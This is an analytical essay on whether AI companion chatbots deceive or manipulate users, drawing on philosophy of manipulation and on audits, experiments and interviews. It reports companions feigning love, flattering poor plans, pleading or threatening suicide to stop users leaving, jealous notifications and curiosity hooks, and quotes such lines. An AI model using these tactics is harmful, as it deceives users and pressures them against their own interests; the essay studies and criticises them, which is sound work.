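The debate over AI sentience makes it harder to call a chatbot's emotional claims false. Babel and colleagues describe a machine's claim to be a self with emotions as "an explicit lie", but say in a footnote that they are agnostic about AI sentience. It is difficult to hold both positions. According to Peters, most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, while some think the evidence is inconclusive. This supports the more modest charge that a company misleads users about its grounds when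 it lets its product profess love without any evidence that it can love. A dealer who sells a painting as a Vermeer without looking into it misleads the buyer in a similar way, even if the painting might turn out to be genuine.

A more specific objection to "I missed you" is that missing someone takes time. A language model computes only when something prompts it. Unless the company runs it in the background, it does nothing between a user's goodbye on Friday and her hello on Monday that could amount to missing her. Even someone who suspects that a model feels something while it writes has good reason to disbelieve "I missed you."

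*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) proposes deciding which obligations are useful to attach to an AI system without first settling whether it is conscious. It treats companions designed to exploit people's social instincts as a problem either way. This is sensible advice for lawmakers, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe what she reads.

### How many users believe in the feelings

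Many people attribute some consciousness or understanding to AI, at least when surveyed. In an early study described on the Oxford Uehiro blog, 67% of participants attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT, meaning that there is something it is like to be ChatGPT. In the 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 43% of companion users agreed that AI understands them as a person, and somewhat fewer agreed that it cares about them. The survey didn't cover consciousness, and people can mean different things by "cares". One respondent wrote that AI doesn't care but is "good at making me feel like it does".

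Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that might lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious. People may give the answer they think researchers expect, show loyalty to an online community, or imagine that the chatbot is conscious without believing it. "Some degree" of consciousness is also a low bar. So the 67% probably includes many people who would not bet that chatbots are conscious. The error can also go the other way, since a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one.

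Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's output itself encourages people to see it as conscious or person-like. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which participants judged from conversation samples how likely a chatbot was to be conscious. They tended to give higher ratings when the chatbot displayed emotion or self-reflection, and lower ratings when it displayed knowledge. In *Digital Companionship*, Replika users rated their chatbot as more person-like than ChatGPT users rated theirs, though people inclined to see a chatbot as a person may also be more likely to choose Replika.

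*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes the most extreme cases. It analyzes the conversations of people who had fallen into delusions while using chatbots. All of them misjudged the chatbot's sentience, and in all but one person's logs the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages. Because the researchers studied people who were already in trouble, the results don't show how common this is. But one participant told the chatbot it was as self-aware "as I am as a human", which shows that he believed it was self-aware even though he knew it was an AI.

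Feigned feeling does deceive users like him, but when users regard the empathy as programmed, any deception must come from something else in the message.

### What the affectionate messages could leave behind

A user who knows she is talking to an AI may enjoy "You're the most important person in my life" as a line in a romance, without believing that the AI has feelings. But the line could still lead her to believe, falsely, that whatever produces these messages puts her interests first. That mistake becomes harmful if she asks the companion whether she is spending too much time on the app.

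The notification "I miss you so much. Where have you been?" suggests that the companion spent the day waiting and wrote because it missed the user, when a timer may have sent the message. A user who knows how apps use notifications will probably believe neither, but if she doesn't think about it, she may feel that she owes somebody an answer.

A false claim to miss someone can be justified. Babel and colleagues sort machines into levels by how human they claim to be, and think explicit claims to have emotions are permissible only in rare cases. One of their examples is a machine that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". Few people would object to that sentence for being untrue. The notification makes nearly the same claim, but its purpose is to get someone to open an app.

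The easiest claim to check in "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is the first. The product exists to earn money, and if anyone needs the user to stay, it is the company. A defender could reply that a Replika companion, with one user's settings and memories, does exist for nobody else. Even a user who is certain that chatbots feel nothing could believe the message's flattering account of whom the product serves. She could also reject every word and still feel bad about leaving. No false belief would then explain the feeling, so an objection to the message would have to rest on something other than deception.

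### Why disclosure doesn't answer flattery

"That's a brilliant plan" is a claim about the user's plan, not the chatbot. Knowing everything about machine minds would not show her that the plan has a flaw. In Danaher's terms, flattery is the same kind of deception as a medical robot misleading a patient about her health. He finds this kind philosophically unremarkable because the rules for a human who misleads someone about the world should also apply to a robot. The arguments about behaviour and inner states that help excuse "I missed you" therefore do not help excuse flattery.

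Knowing that the speaker is an AI could even make the praise more convincing. People discount compliments from friends because friends want to be liked and to avoid conflict, but a machine appears to have no such motives. A respondent in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey reasoned that "AI doesn't have an ego. It doesn't have to prove anything to you." This inference is sensible but leaves out the fact that training on human approval can push a model towards agreement, just as wanting to be liked pushes a friend. Users don't learn this from being told that they are talking to an AI. Experiments are needed to show how often people reason like this respondent.

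In the same survey, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Yet 46% trusted the information and advice they got from AI completely or a lot, and 59% found it at least moderately helpful in making personal decisions. A general warning that chatbots flatter would be more useful than a notice that they are AI, but a user who distrusts a chatbot's praise still doesn't know whether her plan is any good. To find out, she has to examine the plan or ask somebody who will.

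Selinger tested the limits of ChatGPT's praise by telling it he was excited about founding a company to sell excrement on a stick. It replied that the idea "might be brilliant" and suggested a satirical product line, a tagline and a social media campaign. He knew that ChatGPT tends to match its user's mood, but the enthusiasm still surprised him. ChatGPT may reasonably have interpreted the message as a joke. Either way, Selinger wasn't deceived, because the business's flaw was obvious. People usually ask about plans that are harder to judge, so they have little basis for doubting the praise.

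Not every warm remark about a plan is deceptive. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose account of robot deception Danaher builds on, give the example of telling a friend who shows you a poem that you can see how much work went into it. Both of you understand that politeness sometimes matters more than candour. Calling a plan "brilliant" may be harmless in the same way when a user wants cheering up about a birthday party. As with the waiter's compliments, the excuse fails once she asks about something serious, such as whether to resign and live on her savings.

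Danaher's definition may not cover all flattery, because it requires an ulterior end, and praise that is purely a side effect of training may have none. He would then have to class such praise as a mistake, like a wrong answer about a date. On Sharkey and Sharkey's account, the cause makes no difference, since the user holds the same false belief about her plan either way. They also think developers share responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen. Given how much research on sycophancy has been published, a developer could hardly claim to be surprised by this one.

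## The view that pressure can manipulate without deceiving

A user may not believe an AI's message that says "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and still stay for another ten minutes because closing the app feels unkind. She hasn't been deceived, and if manipulation has to be hidden, she hasn't been manipulated either, since a guilt trip this obvious hides very little. Many philosophers think she still has a complaint, because guilt, nagging and sulking can steer people who see what is happening.

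Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the rival theories of manipulation. In its running example, Irving has run out of arguments for getting Tonya to do what he wants and is looking for a method short of force. He can charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk if she refuses. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, and Tonya would notice most of them.

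### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message changes what someone does without her thinking about it. None of Irving's tactics does that to Tonya. The guilt-inducing farewell doesn't do it either, since the user has to read and understand it before it can have any effect. The young woman who had decided to delete Replika, but wavered after its farewell, was thinking harder about the decision than before.

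A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. That covers the farewell, but also dressing up for a date and showing people graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey points out. Because this version doesn't distinguish dressing well from guilt-tripping someone, it is little help with companions, whose every endearment is a non-rational influence.

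Trickery theories better explain how someone can be manipulated without being deceived. Beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards: a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. This includes causing a false belief, but also making someone feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong. The guilt need not change her beliefs, just as a nervous passenger can be afraid without believing that the plane will crash. A user who says goodnight to a chatbot has probably wronged nobody. If the chatbot's farewell makes her feel guilty anyway, her guilt doesn't suit the situation, even though her beliefs are true.

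Noggle's definition is hard to apply to chatbots because it uses the manipulator's own standards. Irving manipulates Tonya if *he* thinks her guilt is out of place. It is far from clear that a language model thinks anything about how guilty someone should feel for saying goodbye.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey quotes. A doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but takes it anyway, to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not enormously difficult.

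This example doesn't depend on a false belief. The doctor may really be upset, and the patient knows it. Chen and Hiniker describe something similar. One participant's AI companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling him "my boy best friend", which it took a little better. Nothing in her account suggests she thought the companion was a man. She changed her wording to avoid a scene. Another participant said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, and he asked over and over whether she really did. She kept swearing it, but he wouldn't believe her. This is much the same tactic as Irving's nagging.

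It is hard to say how much pressure is too much, since even "Do you have to go?" puts some pressure on a polite person. Most of the philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works through it, so they don't offer a complete theory.

In 2025 Noggle tried to bring trickery and pressure together by proposing that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Pressure does so through weakness of will, when someone acts against her own judgment of what is best. This fits a user who thinks she should be asleep, stays up to comfort her AI companion, and regrets it in the morning. It also suggests why a notice that she is talking to an AI might not protect her, because a weak-willed person already believes she should act differently. But giving in to pressure isn't always weak-willed. A father who buys ice cream to stop his child's nagging may be right that an hour's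 peace is worth the money, and the child has still manipulated him.

### Overreaching and unwarranted guilt

Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) treats manipulativeness as a character vice of excess, on Aristotle's model of virtue as a mean between extremes. A manipulative person tries too hard, or in the wrong ways, to direct what other people do. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home.

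This view is useful for thinking about goodbyes, because a companion shouldn't have to avoid all influence. One that tells a student at three in the morning to get some sleep before her exam is steering her, and few people would object. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it in the evening. The company may well like that line because it invites him back, but the companion doesn't contest his decision to leave. A companion that says "Please don't leave" does contest that decision, even though when to stop chatting is about as purely a user's own business as any choice she makes on the app.

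However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey objects that defining manipulation as excessive pressure is too broad. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop is also pressing too hard, but he is tiresome rather than manipulative.

Anne Barnhill's workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, comes closer to explaining what is wrong with the farewell by comparing two cases. In the first, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father Mike's real objection is the expense, but he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it, and she feels guilty and does so. Barnhill considers only the first case manipulative, because guilt is an appropriate response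 to embezzling but not to taking a holiday. The manipulation doesn't depend on secrecy, since Janice might be "lucidly aware" of what her father is doing and cancel anyway.

Closing an app is much more like going to Brazil than like embezzling. Barnhill adds that manipulation makes people fall short in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably so in the circumstances. The farewell also meets this condition, because guilt tends to make people put their own plans second, which here may be sleep, work or dinner with friends.

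### Indifference to reasons

Barnhill later published a version of the story in which Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses that version as evidence that manipulation need not be hidden. The published version suits chatbots better than the draft does, because we can judge whether guilt is a fitting response to a goodbye without knowing what the model thinks about guilt. Klenk also describes Zaire, an online marketer about to turn 30 who keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She had no plans for children, but she begins to have doubts even though she knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it.

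Klenk's further argument against the hidden-influence theory bears directly on disclosure. If manipulation must be hidden, whether someone is being manipulated depends on how alert they are. A car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would stop manipulating him as soon as the customer saw through it, even by luck, though the salesman had changed nothing. People who failed to notice would then seem partly to blame, and lawmakers would be tempted to educate the public and leave the salesmen alone.

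Applied to AI companions, this theory implies that a company could keep guilt-tripping its users without manipulating them, as long as it explained the tactic to them. A defender of the theory might accept that, since a good explanation would let many users laugh at the plea to stay. But it is harder to accept in the case of a user who has read the explanation and still can't bring herself to leave.

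On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates a person if he aims to make her do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she has for it. He first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care.

On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the person chose the method. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, imagines a politician who doesn't care about protecting the environment but gives voters good arguments for it because arguments win votes. He counts this as manipulation even though the voters may be right to agree with her. For him, influence doesn't have to be purely logical to avoid being manipulative, since a picture or a display of emotion can also show someone a reason.

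Suppose a user says goodnight to a chatbot halfway through telling it about her job interview. If it replies, "Do you want to tell me how it ended first?", it points to a reason she may have to stay. The reply "I need you!" does so only if something really needs her. Applying Klenk's test means asking whether the people or process behind this plea would have dropped it if they had found that it showed her no reason to stay. A company that kept the plea because it made sessions longer would not have dropped it. Outsiders can rarely see such decisions, and Klenk says his criterion needs more work before anyone can apply it routinely.

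### Why standing affection is harder to condemn

"You're the most important person in my life" is much less manipulative on most of these theories. It wasn't tied to a goodbye or a purchase, so it didn't make any choice harder for the user. A critic like Baron, who objects to excessive steering, would find little steering in it.

On Barnhill's account, the answer depends on what the affection is supposed to be a reason *for*. She thinks it is manipulative to bake cookies before showing a house to buyers, because a pleasant smell is a bad reason to buy a house. A bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window isn't being manipulative, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie. An affectionate companion is mostly like the bakery, since its users want affection and a loving message is a fair sample of what it offers. The company becomes more like the house seller if it uses the warmth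 to sway decisions to which warmth is irrelevant, such as whether to trust the companion's advice about money.

Klenk defines manipulation more broadly. If a company makes a companion affectionate because affection keeps users subscribed, and doesn't care whether the endearments show them any reason to subscribe, that is also manipulation under his definition. He accepts this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself. He says that lovers may manipulate each other legitimately and that parents often manipulate small children. On this view, calling the farewell manipulative isn't enough to condemn it, and the objection has to rest on something else, such as the unwarranted guilt. Klenk admits that an account like his risks classing too much of what generative AI produces as manipulative.

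Affection also makes later pressure possible. A doctor's displeasure wouldn't move a patient who didn't care what the doctor thought, and a companion's plea has little force on the first evening but much more after months of endearments. Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships in ways that benefit the product and harm the user. On a pressure theory, "deceptive" is the wrong word for some of these designs, but "pattern" is right, because two apps could send the same loving message and it would be fair to think worse of the one that later used the attachment to stop people leaving.

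### When a friend asks someone to stay

A defender of the farewell can reply that friends often do this. "You're not going already? I've hardly seen you this month" is an appeal to guilt, and a friendship without such remarks would be rather cold. Friendship doesn't excuse every appeal of this kind, since, as Noggle observes, much of the wrong that people do to friends and loved ones is manipulation. Still, most people would not object to this remark.

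The theories can explain why a friend doesn't manipulate a guest by telling him that his leaving early hurts her. Her hurt is a reason for him to stay, and if he didn't know about it, he was missing something relevant. Telling him reveals that reason, which is what Klenk asks of an honest influence. A little guilt may even be appropriate, so she isn't manipulative by Barnhill's test either.

Feeling real hurt doesn't excuse every way of expressing it. In the published story, Mike manipulates Janice even though he may be truly afraid for her. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation, when it is wrong, breaks the terms of the relationship, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey finds plausible. Most friendships allow an occasional complaint when one friend leaves early, but few allow one every night.

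The comparison with a friend defends the companion only if somebody is hurt when the user leaves. A friend who pretends to be hurt to keep a guest at the table is manipulating the guest. On the pressure view, this is true even if the guest sees through the pretence and stays because leaving would be awkward.

Whether a chatbot can be hurt is disputed, and its plea for a user to stay is weak evidence of hurt, just as its loving sentences are weak evidence of love. If a companion did suffer each time a customer left, the user's guilt might be fitting, and the companion's plea would be comparable to a friend's. That would not excuse the company, which would have built a creature that suffers and made money from people's pity for it. A pet shop that trained its puppies to howl at departing customers would also be at fault, even if the puppies' distress was real.

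A companion's plea to stay puts the most pressure on conscientious users who are unsure whether it is sentient. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was "an AI, a program" but came to feel negligent for having created something whose existence seemed to depend on their conversations. The user wanted to know how it could go on alone, "Sentient being or not". A company could relieve this worry instead. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved out if their owners looked after them well, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a similar happy ending might make it easier for people to let a companion go.

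Christian Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other. One reason to agree is the difference in scale. A friend who pleads too often with guests to stay gets fewer visits, and she has a limited number of guests. An app can plead with every user at every goodbye, and its owner may profit even if this drives some of them away.

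### Whether anyone has to intend it

One might object that a language model, unlike Irving, who wants something from Tonya, doesn't want anything, so its farewell can't manipulate a user any more than a sad song can.

Philosophers had already relaxed the requirement of intent for human beings. Baron argued in 2014 that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting his way and be reckless about how he does it, and that he may not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents look very much like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, which reports both arguments, adds that children can behave manipulatively before they are old enough to form complicated intentions. These examples show that people can manipulate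 without scheming, but they don't fully answer the objection, because Joan and the children still want something.

The survey then describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could easily settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen it. Some philosophers say that such an algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". That may be the tidiest use of the word, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the result.

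Klenk's account of manipulation relies on function rather than intention. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and this explains the design whether or not anyone meant to trap them. A chatbot's farewell would have this kind of function if it is there because it keeps people talking. A plea that a model learned from romance novels has no such function if nobody has tested or selected it. It gains one once an automated system compares farewells and keeps those that best prolong conversations, even if no employee reads them.

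Another reply is that an algorithm manipulates people if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it, even if they didn't intend it. A company selling romantic AI companions can foresee that users will say goodnight and that romantic characters tend to plead with them to stay. It can also test a few thousand goodbyes before release. A company that did this and corrected the problems it found would have a decent defense against a complaint about one stray plea, unlike a company that never tested. Negligence may not be enough under the AI Act, whose ban on manipulation includes the word "purposefully".

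A company can avoid using pleas to retain customers even if, as it might argue, any model trained on human writing is bound to plead now and then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey has a good reply to a similar defence of nudges, the small design choices that steer people's decisions. Passengers on a packed subway train inevitably bump into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival job candidate out of the door.

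It is harder to say who is responsible when a user wrote the character. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to break up with a companion that another user had created, and it threatened suicide. Its creator presumably wanted a vivid character and wasn't trying to keep a stranger talking to it. If manipulation requires a person who intends the result, it seems nobody manipulated the participant. That is hard to accept, because the threat left her afraid to try such a relationship again. The negligence reply gives a better answer. The company can't review every character in advance, but it can limit what any of them may do when a user wants to leave.

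The charge of manipulation is weaker if a user wrote the possessive character herself for entertainment. Even then, the company could give her a way to leave the role-play and end the conversation.

### The four messages under the three views

A notification such as "I miss you so much. Where have you been?" puts a little pressure on a user who feels she owes an explanation. A single one is trivial, but the pressure is more serious when such notifications are regular or express a grievance. The participant who was visiting her boyfriend also got notifications asking why she was with someone else and telling her "I could be better."

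Telling a user "That's a brilliant plan" puts no pressure on them. Barnhill would still call flattery manipulative where it plays on vanity, gullibility or insecurity. Klenk's account fits this example even more closely if the model praises plans because people like praise, regardless of whether the plans are good.

The user in this table knows that she is talking to an AI.

| Message | An informed user is not manipulated | Feigned feeling deceives | Pressure can manipulate without deceiving |
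|---|---|---|---|
| "You're the most important person in my life." | Not manipulative. She wanted affection and can see what it is. | Deceptive if she believes in the feeling, or concludes that the product puts her interests first. | Usually not manipulative, since it makes no choice harder. Klenk's broader account may include it. |
| "I miss you so much. Where have you been?" | Not manipulative if she understands what notifications are for. | Deceptive if she thinks that something spent the day missing her. | Mild pressure, and more serious if it is frequent or reproachful. |
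| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | Not manipulative if she recognises the guilt trip, though she may overlook the commercial motive. | Deceptive if she believes that the companion needs her or exists only for her. | Manipulative even if she believes none of it, provided that her leaving hurts nobody. |
| "That's a brilliant plan." | Manipulative if she mistakes habitual agreement for an assessment. | Deceptive if she believes it, whatever she thinks about machine feelings. | No pressure, but manipulative if it plays on a weakness or ignores whether the plan is any good. |

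The disagreements behind these verdicts come down to three points:

- What the user must know. On the view that informed users aren't manipulated, she needs a rough idea of how a message works on her and what it is for, so a plain statement of the commercial motive would go a long way. On the deception view she has to disbelieve whatever the message falsely suggests, and in the case of flattery that means seeing what is wrong with her own plan. Pressure theorists think that she can know all of this and still give in, though knowing it may help her resist.
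- Whether the influence must be hidden. Defenders of informed users say yes. Deception can take place in full view of everyone except the person it fools, but it does need her to be wrong about something. Pressure needs neither secrecy nor error.
- Whether anyone must intend it. This divides the views internally as well. The hidden-influence definition includes "targeting" a weakness, which is hard to do by accident. Some critics of feigned feeling look for an ulterior purpose, while others judge only by the false belief. Among the theories in this section, Noggle's definition of 1996 requires a manipulator with standards of his own, Klenk's later account requires only a function, and the negligence reply requires a company that should have taken more care.

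## What happens when a chatbot pleads with a departing user

If pressure can influence people who believe none of it, a chatbot's guilt-inducing farewell should delay at least some users who know they are talking to an AI. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by auditing real apps and then running experiments on about 3,500 American adults. They studied goodbyes because a goodbye is the one moment when a user has said outright that she wants to stop. They also checked whether people say goodbye to software. On three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users did so before leaving, more often after longer conversations. The rest left without saying goodbye, so the companion had no farewell to answer.

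### The audit of six apps

For the audit, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, starting afresh each time so that no companion could draw on an earlier conversation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random. Two people read all the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, agreeing almost every time.

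Flourish, the wellness app, used none of the tactics. On the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. (The first version of the paper gave an overall figure of 43%.)

The total includes remarks that differ greatly in seriousness. The most common tactic, "premature exit", appeared in 128 replies, with lines like "You're leaving already?", which is close to what a friend might say. Guilt-inducing replies, which imply that the user's departure hurts the companion, followed 79 goodbyes, or about 8% of those on the five apps. The companions also pressed the user for an answer in 74 replies, tried to make the user curious in 58, described holding the user back in 50, and ignored the goodbye in 12. Some replies combined two tactics. At a rate of 8%, someone who says goodnight every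 evening would get a guilt-inducing reply about twice a month, assuming that companions treat long-term users as they treated GPT-4o.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction, because all of these companions were replying to a stranger. De Freitas and colleagues infer that the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour and don't depend on a long relationship. The inference is fair as a description of what a new user will meet, but weaker as an explanation of where the pleas come from. On apps full of user-written characters, the popular ones may be popular partly because they are clingy.

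### Six replies to the same goodbye

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a GPT-4 chatbot that imitated the style of commercial companions. The researchers had told them that Jessie was an AI. Each participant then chose one of three stock goodbyes to send and received one of six replies at random. Five replies came from the audit, and the sixth was a neutral goodbye. Participants could then click a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for extra minutes but did not announce it beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

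The table gives averages for what people did after reading Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Time until they left | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Guilt-inducing farewell: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 10.5 |
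| Demand for an answer: "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint: Jessie grabs the user by the arm and says "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Curiosity hook: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The guilt-inducing farewell had the weakest effect. On average, it delayed people by 26 seconds and drew less than one message per person, so many participants must have left without answering it.

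Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that the tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14-fold. That figure is for messages sent after the curiosity hook, and it looks large mainly because the neutral goodbye drew only about one message for every four people. The hook kept people chatting 82 seconds longer. Its wording also accounts for part of its lead. A chatbot like Jessie writes only in reply, so anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to send a message first. That explains one message, but people sent between three and four, averaging about five words each, compared with about ten for the other tactics.

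### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After leaving, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. De Freitas and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a reply raised a particular feeling and whether people who felt it more also stayed longer or wrote more.

Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hook on all three measures. After the guilt-inducing farewell, curiosity had the opposite effect, perhaps because a needy chatbot put people off. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time. People who felt cornered seem to have sent a quick retort and left. One participant answered the guilt-inducing farewell with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", and another asked the arm-grabbing Jessie "Are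 you threatening me?" Such replies count as engagement in the table, although the chatbot clearly hadn't persuaded these people to stay.

Enjoyment explained none of the effects, so it is hard to defend the tactics by saying that people stayed because they were having a good time.

The plea delayed people, but there is no sign that guilt was the reason either, so the experiment is weak support for critics who say guilt trips work on informed users. The researchers had expected this result, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are already close to, and fifteen minutes is too short to become close to Jessie.

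Politeness, rather than guilt, may explain why some people kept talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each tactic, and coded what people wrote. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Participants were polite in 42.8% of the conversations overall and in 54.2% of those with the guilt-inducing farewell, where only 20.8% pushed back. When the chatbot confessed that it was afraid of being alone again, one person assured it that it had been "more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". The hook again produced a different pattern, as every coded participant showed curiosity and hardly any objected.

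The paper's finding that best fits the pressure account is that some people announce a second time that they are leaving, and soften it so as not to hurt a program. But the researchers coded no conversations that followed the neutral goodbye, so they can't tell how much of this politeness came from the pleas and how much people bring to any farewell. The mediation results also need some caution, because the study randomized which reply people got but not how they felt about it, and people rated their feelings only after they had stayed or left. Staying could have shaped those ratings, since someone who had chatted for another five minutes might well conclude that she must have been curious.

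A further experiment tested whether a longer conversation makes people easier to keep from leaving. It assigned 1,160 people, in a sample chosen to resemble the US population, to chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before they got a neutral goodbye or a curiosity hook. The hook worked equally well after either length of chat. It also raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at around 57. So a hook doesn't need a bond between user and chatbot to work, but the experiment didn't include the guilt-inducing farewell, which is the tactic most likely to depend on one.

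### Which tactics people hold against the company

In the last experiment, which was about blame, the researchers asked 1,137 people to imagine using a fictional company's app, showed them a goodbye with one of the six replies, and asked how they would regard the company. The neutral reply this time was a curt "Okay. That's all for now".

The two most emotional tactics, the restraint and the guilt-inducing farewell, raised readers' average intention to stop using the app to 74 and 70 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 after the neutral reply. Both also made readers more willing to warn others about the app and to say that the company deserved to be sued. After the curiosity hook, intention to quit averaged 43, and answers to the other questions did not differ reliably from those after the neutral reply.

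If real customers behave like these readers, the guilt-inducing farewell is bad for business, since it keeps people for the fewest seconds and causes nearly the most resentment. A company acting on these results would drop the pleas but keep the hooks. Some of the people who met Jessie expressed this resentment unprompted. One posted a screenshot on Reddit, and other participants called the chatbot clingy and possessive and compared it with former friends and partners.

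De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by a curiosity hook. His own data suggest they are slightly better at it than that, since readers rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They didn't mind the hook much, which is reasonable given that television serials use the same trick. But a serial has a next episode, while a language model that says it has one more thing to tell the user may not have settled what that thing is. If it hasn't, the hook gives the user a small false belief that a notice about AI would not correct.

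Summarising the research for a talk, De Freitas (2026) adds in *The Prompt* that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. He calls this a cognitive defence. It gives some support to the theory that manipulation has to be hidden, because it suggests that a tactic works less well on people who see through it. But the defence here is suspicion about the message's purpose, since everyone who chatted with Jessie already knew that she was an AI.

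### How far the experiments reach

Participants all knew that Jessie was a chatbot, but their behavior still depended on which message they were randomly assigned. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it "doesn't change how our brain works in response". The experiments can't support her claim about the brain's response, because they included nobody who believed that Jessie was human and so can't show whether such people would have stayed longer. Someone who thinks informed users can protect themselves could also point out that the average participant left within two minutes, whatever Jessie wrote.

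The situation was artificial in ways that could push the results up or down. The researchers told participants in the main experiment to say goodbye, so the pleas didn't have to overcome a real wish to leave. Some participants may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the job they were paid three dollars to do. The experiment also used only one wording for each tactic, so the table ranks only those particular sentences, and a subtler guilt trip might work better than "I exist solely for you".

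The stakes were also small. The conversation could last ten minutes at most, and a half-minute delay falls far short of the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. More important, the participants had no history with Jessie. According to the Harvard Gazette article, De Freitas found in earlier work that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. We can't safely predict how a plea affects those users from how it affected paid participants.

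### When the companion is a partner of several months

Chen and Hiniker studied 16 people of this kind, from seven countries, who had entered relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. The relationships had lasted from about a month to two years. Each participant gave an interview of about an hour. Thirteen also kept a "diary", mostly by choosing screenshots from old chats in response to prompts about, for example, a bedtime conversation. Six of the 16 had formed their relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Grok or DeepSeek.

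The threats and jealous notifications these companions sent are the most alarming examples, but much of the effort to keep users talking was quieter and began before anyone said goodbye. One young man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and it cheered him up. The conversation might have ended there, but the companion asked whether he now felt warmth or just relief. Another told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his studies to its fears.

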